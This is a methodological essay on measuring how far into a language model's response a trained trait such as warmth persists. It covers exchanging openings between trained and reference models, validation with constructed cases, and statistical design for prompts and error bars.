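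Qi, Qiu and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly align the early part of a response and that the rest follows from it. They warn that training on shortened data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from human values. They also acknowledge having no theory of which parts of a response determine preferences.

This handover comes closer than their other experiments to measuring carry-over, but two choices limit what it shows about traits. The reward model scored the trained model's opening as well as the reference model's continuation, so a good opening could raise the reward even if it didn't affect the continuation. Rewards also combine accuracy, tone, layout and other qualities, so a correct first sentence might account for most of the reward in a reply whose warmth comes entirely from the last paragraph.

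### Four combinations of opening and continuation

In a full exchange, each model continues its own opening and the other model's. A judge scores only the continuation, without being told which model wrote either part. The scores below are invented.

| Opening by | Trained model continues | Reference model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | T = 60 | TR = 20 |
| Reference model | RT = 35 | R = 10 |

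The trained model normally leads by 50 points. After an off-character opening from the reference model, it scores 35, which is 25 points above the reference score:

recovery = (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.5

When the reference model continues the trained model's opening, it scores 10 points more than usual:

carry-over = (20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.2

If the effects of the opening and of the continuing model were additive, the two shares would sum to 1, but here they sum to 0.7. The other 15 points appear only when the trained model continues its own opening, perhaps because it builds on an early kind remark that the reference model would drop. A sum above 1 would mean that the two effects overlap, which could happen if the scale has a ceiling and either a warm opening or a warm model is enough to get near it.

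To get a curve, the researcher repeats the exchange with openings of different lengths, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens. If recovery falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over these lengths, the trained model still shows most of the trait after a short neutral opening but increasingly continues in the neutral style as the opening gets longer. The length at which recovery drops below 0.5 is one measure of the trait's depth, in tokens of off-character text needed to suppress half of it.

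All four scores have to be measured again at each length, because the text after token 200 is a different part of the answer from the text after token 25. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), which replaces one AI agent with another partway through a series of tasks, notes the same difficulty. Moving the replacement point changes both the history the new model inherits and the work that remains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history's length. When measuring a trait, scoring a fixed window, such as the 50 tokens after the handover, at least keeps the amount of scored text the same.

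*The Handoff Tax* (2026), another study of agents, sets its handover points before the main runs, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the first model's usual finishing step. In its basic condition, the second model receives the full record with no message about the handover. A trait study should also choose the lengths of the openings in advance and pass them on without comment. It should stop and restart generation even when a model continues its own opening, so that any effect of the interruption is present in all four conditions.

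### Pressure to stay coherent

A model that continues someone else's text tends to match it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) measured this for writing style, which, like warmth, is diffuse. The study concerns resellers who switch a customer to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. One model wrote the first four replies, another wrote the fifth, and a classifier estimated which model had written the fifth. Across ten pairs of models, the switch raised the classifier's log-odds for the earlier model by 6.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700.

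The second model matched the style of the earlier replies rather than copying their words. Only 1.3% of the eight-token sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared in the earlier conversation. Having a third model restate the earlier replies removed 2.7 or 4.3 of the 6.5 points, depending on the model used. When Tian had the replies rewritten in a third model's style, the new reply moved towards that style instead.

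Much of the effect faded within one or two turns, although some remained up to the twelfth. Replies most resembled the earlier model at the beginning. If the same happens within a single response, the first sentence after a handover will show more carry-over than a sentence 100 tokens later. Scoring an early and a late window of the response would show whether the trained model returns to its trait slowly or not at all.

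Some models were much easier to influence than others. Open models moved between 6.8 and 12.9 points towards the style of the model they took over from. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took over from an open model, they moved 4.0 and 0.2 points towards its style. Carry-over therefore depends partly on the reference model, and a high value may only show that this model adopts the style of whatever text it continues.

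The trained and reference models are probably about equally likely to continue in the style of an opening they are given, since they differ by only one round of training. But training for agreeableness, for example, could make a model more likely to adopt any tone. To check, the researcher can give both models openings in an unrelated style, such as pompous or archaic prose, and compare how closely they follow it.

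Tian switched models between replies, so these results cover whole turns and don't give a number of tokens. They also concern the features that identify a model, which include its use of headings and lists and may include warmth. Formatting accounted for 63% of the effect when the cheaper model came from the same company.

### Joins that the model notices

The model could also recover because it notices that it didn't write the opening. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other choice. In one version, the inserted text formed roughly the first 25 words of the model's answer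 and stopped mid-sentence.

The researchers recorded whether the model's final position went against the inserted text and, separately, whether the model said the text wasn't its own when asked. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of opposing insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned text it had written. Recognising an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated across models, types of insertion and directions, with a correlation of 0.08. When the opening was inserted, Opus recognised it but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without recognising it in 12%.

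Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much better at recognising it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended far more on which choice the text argued for. In all eight models, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher when the text argued against the model's usual choice than when it argued for it.

This is encouraging for the exchange, because it suggests that recovery mostly reflects a model's own inclinations rather than suspicion about the text. But the argument is weaker for warmth than for a choice between games, where Wang and colleagues could change the style while keeping the position the same. A cold opening given to a warm model is off-character because of its style, so the two causes of recovery are hard to separate.

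One useful control is to have the trained model continue an equally warm opening written by a third model. Suppose its continuation scores 60 after its own opening and 52 after the third model's. Both openings are equally warm, so a lack of warmth can't explain the 8-point drop. Some of the drop after the reference model's opening may therefore also come from unfamiliar wording.

Technical traces can also reveal the join. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. The trained and reference models normally share a vocabulary, so a researcher can pass the exact tokens from one to the other and avoid odd breaks within words. Ending the opening at a complete sentence also makes the join less abrupt.

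*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) has a prompt that could test how noticeable the joins are. It tells the model there is a 50% chance that someone else wrote the beginning of its response, and asks it to look for an abrupt change of style or an unfamiliar voice. This check belongs in a separate run because Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance made them resist inserted text more often and also disown more of their own.

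### Openings that leave little room

An opening affects the content of the rest of the reply as well as its tone. If the reference model starts a reply with "Here are the four documents you need:", almost any model will continue with a list of documents. A warmth-trained model might score no higher than its reference on that list, which would make recovery zero. A zero here wouldn't show that the training was shallow, because the opening left few chances to be warm.

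The problem grows with the length of the opening. If the opening takes up 200 tokens of a 250-token answer, little may remain except a closing line. For a trait such as agreeing with false claims, the opening may already contain the answer, so the continuation can only explain or retract it.

To separate content from tone, the researcher can have another model rewrite the trained model's opening in a neutral tone while keeping its content. The trained model then continues both versions. If its continuation scores 60 after the original, 50 after the neutral rewrite and 35 after the reference model's opening, the change of tone lowers the score by 10 points. The other 15 points come from differences in content, or from other differences between the neutral rewrite and the reference model's opening.

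Rewriting introduces errors of its own. Two people who checked 100 of Tian's rewritten replies found that 6% to 18% had lost important content. Leaving out the short rewrites reduced some of the measured effects by 20% to 40%.

### When the two models barely differ

A small normal lead, T − R, makes carry-over and recovery unstable. If the errors in the average scores are independent, the standard error of a recovery of r is approximately

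SE(r) = √(SE_RT² + r² × SE_T² + (1 − r)² × SE_R²) / (T − R)

If each average has a standard error of 2 points and the lead is 50 points, a recovery of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. If the lead is only 5 points, the standard error of the recovery is 0.49, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 1.46, which is compatible with both no recovery and complete recovery.

This is most likely to happen late in a response, where the trained model's lead may have faded. The recovery curve will then swing widely at the positions that matter most for measuring depth. Plotting T, R, TR and RT in points beside the ratios shows the cause. The researcher can also set a minimum lead in advance and report only the points when the lead is smaller.

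Averaging the ratios of individual prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose the trained model leads the reference by 40 points on one prompt, and by 20 after a neutral opening. On another prompt it leads by 1 point, and happens to lead by 3 after a neutral opening. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Adding up the points first gives 23/41, or 0.56, which summarizes the two prompts much better.

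### A whole turn as the opening

Maiya and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which a character-trained model continues from its reference model's text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones. They first used preference training, which they call "distillation" because the preferred answers came from a larger model. They then trained the model on its own reflections and conversations, which they call "introspection".

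The trained models then answered 500 prompts, each with one of eight instructions to drop the role, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." A classifier tried to identify the persona from each answer. Averaged over the three models, full character training scored highest, ahead of distillation alone, activation steering and system prompts. Steering did well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

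This measures robustness, not token depth. Some of the instructions ask directly for a neutral tone, and a model that complies may just be following instructions well, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean its character is superficial.

Their test across turns is closer to an exchange of openings, because a trained model takes over after the original model's first reply. The user's second message was always "Tell me more." The table shows how well the classifier identified the persona in the second reply, as F1 averaged over the 11 personas.

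| Model | Distillation only | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Introspective training clearly helped all three models return to character after an ordinary first reply. Maiya and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

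The F1 of 0.79 measures how well the classifier identified the persona, not what share of the trait returned. The classifier chooses among the 11 personas and has no option for an ordinary assistant, so a faint trace of sarcasm could be enough for a correct answer. We can't tell how much of the normal difference between the models remained without scores for second replies that follow the trained model's own first reply and for second replies from the original model.

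Replacing a whole turn gives only one point on a recovery curve, since the test doesn't compare short first replies with long ones. The second reply also begins at a new assistant header, where a model may return to its usual behaviour more easily than it would mid-sentence. Results from Wang and colleagues fit this idea. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without recognising the insertion in 28% of cases when the inserted text was an earlier reply, compared with 12% when it was the opening of the current one. But in the earlier-reply cases, the user also asked for a final answer, which may have prompted the model to reconsider.

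Maiya and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could repeat this test with openings of different lengths. The original model would write the first 25, 50, 100 or 200 tokens of a reply, and a trained model would finish it. Running the test on models from both stages of training would show whether introspection helps after a short off-character opening or only after a long one.

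## Checking the measures against known cases and planning the study

Before applying any of these measures to a character-trained model, a researcher can test the measure on responses where the right answer is known. Neuroscientists test methods for finding how soon the brain responds to an image or a sound in the same way. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, added an artificial signal that started at exactly 160 milliseconds to simulated brain recordings, then ran six methods for finding the start. Over 10,000 runs, all six tended to place it too late, with median errors of 22 to 44 milliseconds. Researchers couldn't have measured this error in real recordings, because nobody knows when the signals in those begin.

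### Switching models at a known token

The simplest known case is a response in which the trained model generates the first 0, 25, 100 or 400 tokens and the reference model generates the rest. If the study scores only the first 400 tokens, the scored text comes entirely from the reference model when the switch is at 0, and entirely from the trained model when it is at 400. For the switch at 400, a measure should return "at least 400 tokens", because the scored text doesn't show where the trained model's part ends.

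The switch determines which model wrote each token, but the warmth may continue after the trained model stops writing. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a model that takes over mid-response receives the text but not the earlier model's stored activations. Any unwritten plan for a kind remark is therefore lost, but a warm opening can still lead the reference model to continue warmly.

*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect deliberately. A small preference-trained model drafts the start of a response, and a large base model takes over once it assigns the draft's latest tokens a high enough probability. On prompts that test harmlessness, Llama-3-70B's responses beat a comparison response 47% of the time when it wrote alone and 98% of the time with a drafted opening. The draft could run to 512 tokens and the score covered the whole response, so some of the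 gain came from the draft itself. But the base models also predicted the next 50 tokens of a well-aligned response better the more of it they had been given, and the improvement was steepest at the start.

A gradual decline in warmth after the switch is therefore not a fault in the measure. Divergence from the reference model, however, must be exactly zero from token 101 on. The two writers can be treated as a single model that changes its weights after token 100, and from then on its predictions are the reference model's own. A nonzero divergence there points to a mistake in the code, such as an off-by-one error in the position count. Recovery should also be zero, apart from sampling noise, when the reference model supplies an opening of more than 100 tokens, because the trained model then generates none of the text.

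To test a forecast score, the researcher can let the reference model write the first 100 tokens and then toss a coin to decide which model writes the rest. When sampling completions of a shorter opening, the researcher needs to toss again for each one. The first 100 tokens contain no information about the toss, so the forecasts for warmer and cooler responses should separate only after that point. If they separate earlier, the researcher has probably mistaken noise in the averages for a difference between openings.

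### Editing text so that the trait stops

To make the warmth itself stop at a known token, the researcher needs later text that the warm opening did not influence. The researcher can have another model rewrite the trained model's opening in a neutral tone, let the reference model continue from that version, and then replace the neutral opening with the original warm one. Human raters should confirm that the text after the opening is no warmer than the reference model's usual text at that position.

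In a constructed example, warm text scores 60, neutral text scores 10, and the warmth stops at token k. The local lead over the reference model is 50 points up to token k and zero afterwards. The cumulative lead at a later token t is 50 × k/t, which is half its initial value at t = 2k. A rule that defines depth as the point where the cumulative lead halves would therefore double the true depth, giving 50 tokens instead of 25 and 200 instead of 100. Halving the result would correct this for a trait that stops abruptly, but not for one that fades.

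Local scores can also mislead, because in a 50-token window, a trait that stays at full strength until token 25 and then stops gets the same score as one that stays at half strength through token 50. Two 25-token windows at the start of the response would distinguish these cases.

The next table lists further constructed cases, each of which can expose a particular fault.

| Constructed case | Expected result | What another result suggests |
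|---|---|---|
| Warm text edited to end at token 100 | Local lead drops to zero there | If later scores stay high, the opening is influencing the rater |
| One late paragraph edited to be warm | Local lead only in that paragraph | If the score misses it, the rater or probe is insensitive late in a response |
| Warm greeting added to a reference answer | Local lead only in the first window | If probe readings stay high, the probe is picking up earlier text |
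| Same informal register in every sentence | Flat local curve | If the curve slopes, the score depends on position or layout |
| Two samples from the same model | No lead anywhere, so no carry-over or recovery to report | If there is a lead, the samples differ in something other than the model |

The probe tests should use one fixed model to read all the texts. If two models read the same text, their readings can differ at every token regardless of who wrote it, so the difference need not change where one writer's text joins another's.

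Tian found that models answer differently after a long conversation than in a fresh one. When asked for a random digit, Gemma mostly chose 3 in fresh conversations and 7 after long ones. A standard test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model gave a false alarm at least 55% of the time for each of nine models. When Tian compared answers that followed the same conversation and were collected at about the same time, the false-alarm rate for two commercial models was 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. Both samples in a depth study should therefore use the same prompts and, in an exchange, the same openings.

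The training can supply two more checks. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* also describes two models trained on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. A cold-trained model should score as less warm than the untrained model. If it scores as warmer, the measure is responding to fine-tuning in general. The paper also reports warmth after each pass through the warm training data, with the largest rise over the first two passes. A sound measure should rank the untrained model as least warm, the partly trained model next and the fully trained model as warmest.

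### A warmth study from start to finish

If the goal is to measure how far into a 400-token answer warmth training raises a model's warmth, the main quantity is the trained model's lead in local expression at each position. Recovery is a useful second measure.

The study could use the "loving" Llama 3.1 8B from Maiya and colleagues, which was trained to validate feelings and offer kind, hopeful support, with the instruction-tuned Llama it came from as the reference model. Their Gemma 3 4B would be a good second case. Results from Qwen may be harder to interpret, because *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that Gemma models took on a character through distillation much more readily than Qwen models, although prompting worked in both. A small lead in Qwen could mean that the model learned little warmth anywhere, rather than that its warmth is shallow.

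**Prompts and length.** Half the prompts could describe a personal difficulty, such as a failed driving test, and half could ask for practical help, such as with a tax form. None should come from the training data, which included about 500 prompts for each persona. The prompts also have to ask for long answers, because otherwise the trained model's responses would often end before token 300, leaving no text to score there. In one published example, a user says their grandfather is dying. The original Llama writes about 350 words, mostly a numbered list of advice, and the loving version writes about 80. Warmth training also shortened answers in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, from an average of 877 characters to 734. Asking for about 400 words should usually produce more than 400 tokens, and a pilot can check that nearly all responses from both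 models reach 400 tokens.

Both models should keep their usual sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. Lowering it would make repeated answers more alike, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between prompts.

Each response is split at sentence boundaries into nine segments, with two of about 25 tokens covering the first 50 tokens and seven of about 50 covering the next 350. With 400 responses from each of the two models, there are 7,200 segments. A judge model sees the user's message and one segment per call. GLM 4.5 Air would be a poor choice of judge because it wrote the in-character answers that the loving model was trained on.

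Two different judges give more information than many calls to one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten repeated ratings from the same model carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. At least one judge should be an open model that the researcher can store, because Sunkavalli lost access to a judge mid-study when its provider withdrew it. People should also rate a few hundred segments from all positions, including some passages moved to other positions to test whether the judges' standard stays the same.

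A third score could come from SocioT Warmth, the measure used in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. It compares the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to a text after words like "The friend said" with the probability it assigns after words like "The stranger said". Each segment should be scored separately, with these words placed directly before it. Otherwise, they would influence GPT-2's predictions less and less over a long response, and warmth would seem to fade even if it didn't.

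The researcher computes the warmth direction from separate prompts, tests it at early and late positions, and then measures it in both models on the same warm and neutral texts. In the exchange, one model hands over to the other after an opening of 25, 100 or 200 tokens. The judges score the first 50 tokens after the handover and another 50 starting 100 tokens later.

A pilot on about ten other prompts gives the variances needed for planning. Before collecting the main data, the researcher writes down the main comparison, such as the change in the trained model's lead between the first 50 tokens and tokens 301 to 350. The plan should also set the smallest lead for which the study will report recovery as a ratio, the rules for excluding responses, and which test failures would rule out a measure. Tian explored one set of conversations, then fixed nine hypotheses about why style carries over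 and tested them on other conversations, where eight held up. Sunkavalli also fixed a plan in advance and could therefore show clearly that two expected effects had not appeared. The researcher should likewise report a flat depth curve as prominently as a falling one.

### How many prompts

Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so 400 responses to 40 prompts carry less information than 400 responses to 400 prompts. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

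design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 responses per prompt and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 responses therefore carry as much information as 400/3.7, or about 108, independent ones. If the scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a model's average is 25/√108, or about 2.4 points. Treating the responses as independent would give a standard error of 1.25 points and a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

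*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the formula is an approximation, and that for yes-or-no outcomes it is better to model the variation between prompts directly. The assumed correlation is realistic, though. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent responses.

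The same assumptions give these standard errors for other designs.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 3.7 | 108 | 2.40 |
| 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 119 | 2.29 |
| 80 | 5 | 2.2 | 182 | 1.85 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.25 |

Doubling the number of responses to the same 40 prompts barely helps. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that, for a similar kind of average, one response per prompt is best if adding prompts takes no extra resources. A depth study still needs several responses per prompt to separate variation between prompts from variation between responses. Eighty prompts with five responses each is a good compromise. It also keeps the number of prompts above about 50, below which the usual corrections for grouped data give standard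 errors that are too small (*GYROval*, 2026).

These figures are for one model's average, but the study compares two models on the same prompts. A prompt that draws out warmth probably does so in both, and this shared part cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. In the design with 40 prompts, the total variance of 625 splits into 187.5 between prompts and 437.5 within them. If the prompt effects in the two models have a correlation of r, the standard error of the lead is

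SE(lead) = √(2 × (1 − r) × 187.5/40 + 2 × 437.5/400)

The standard error of the lead is 3.4 points if r is 0 and 2.0 if r is 0.8. An 80% chance of detecting a lead at the 5% level requires a true lead of about 2.8 standard errors, or 9.5 points in the first case and 5.6 in the second. Applying the design effect to this comparison would be a mistake because, as *Who Gets Named* points out, it would correct in the wrong direction.

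The main comparison is based on a change in the lead, so that change needs its own standard error. The researcher calculates the change for each prompt, averaging over its responses, and then uses the spread of those changes to calculate the standard error. If the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points over 80 prompts, the standard error is 15/√80, or 1.7 points. The researcher needs a pilot to check whether 15 is realistic.

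### Uncertainty along the curve

Resampling by prompt gives error bars for every position at once. The researcher draws 80 prompts at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses from both models to each prompt drawn, and recalculates the curve. Repeating this about 2,000 times shows how much the curve would vary with a different choice of prompts. Because each response is kept whole, the calculation also preserves the similarity between neighbouring segments.

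If nine segments are tested separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. One solution is to use a single threshold for every segment, based on the largest difference that chance would produce anywhere on the curve. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the reference model's curve from the trained model's, then randomly reverses the sign of the whole difference curve, which is equivalent to swapping the models' labels. After averaging over prompts, the researcher records the largest difference at any position, in standard errors. The researcher repeats the random sign reversals 2,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the recorded differences exceed. To test for a fade, the researcher follows the same procedure using each segment's change from the first segment instead of the lead.

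Even with this correction, the last significant segment is not an estimate of where the trait ends, because its position depends on how much data is collected. In a constructed example, the lead falls evenly from 30 points at the start to zero at token 400. It stays significant until about token 295 with a standard error of 4 points, and until about token 348 with a standard error of 2. More data would make the trait seem to extend further, although the model is the same. FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, a guide from a software project for analysing brain recordings, gives the same warning about the start of a signal. More trials can let researchers detect the signal earlier without changing when it begins.

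The guide also covers a popular test that joins neighbouring significant positions and assesses each run as a whole. A significant result shows that the two conditions differ, but not where the difference starts or stops. In Rousselet's simulations, a method that directly detects points where the curve changes had the smallest average error. That method could suit a trait that stops abruptly, but one that fades gradually has no single point of change.

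Publishing the whole curve with a band around it is therefore better. For the band to cover all positions together, the researcher finds each resampled curve's largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The band then extends on each side by the deviation that only 5% of the resampled curves exceed. For nine independent segments, this is about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single segment. The band is narrower if the segments are correlated.

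Anyone who also needs a single number can find the token at which the lead falls below half its initial value, and repeat this for every resampled curve. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If more than 2.5% of the resampled curves never fall that far, the upper end is "beyond 400 tokens".

### When the measures disagree

The measures measure different things, so they can disagree even if each has passed its tests. For each pattern of results, the table below gives the conclusion it supports, another possible explanation, and a test to distinguish the two.

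| Pattern | What it permits | Rival explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression falls, but recovery is high | The training still has an effect late in a response, but the model shows less of the trait there | After a handover, the model writes the warm opening it had no chance to write earlier | Score text that starts 100 tokens after the handover |
| Expression is flat, but recovery is low | The trait lasts mainly because the model's own opening sustains it | The supplied opening left little room for warmth | Have the model continue a neutral rewrite of its own opening |
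| Probes succeed where text scores fail | The activations contain information related to the trait that the raters can't see in the text | The raters are insensitive at that position | Insert matched warm and neutral sentences there and see whether the raters separate them |
| The forecast settles early, but expression continues | The opening largely determines how warm a response will be, and the warmth itself appears throughout | Variation in the opening's own score dominates the score for the whole response | Forecast the score of only the text after the opening |
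| All measures fall together | The training has less effect later in a response | Late parts of an answer offer few occasions for warmth | Use prompts that put a personal difficulty last and ask the model to answer in order |
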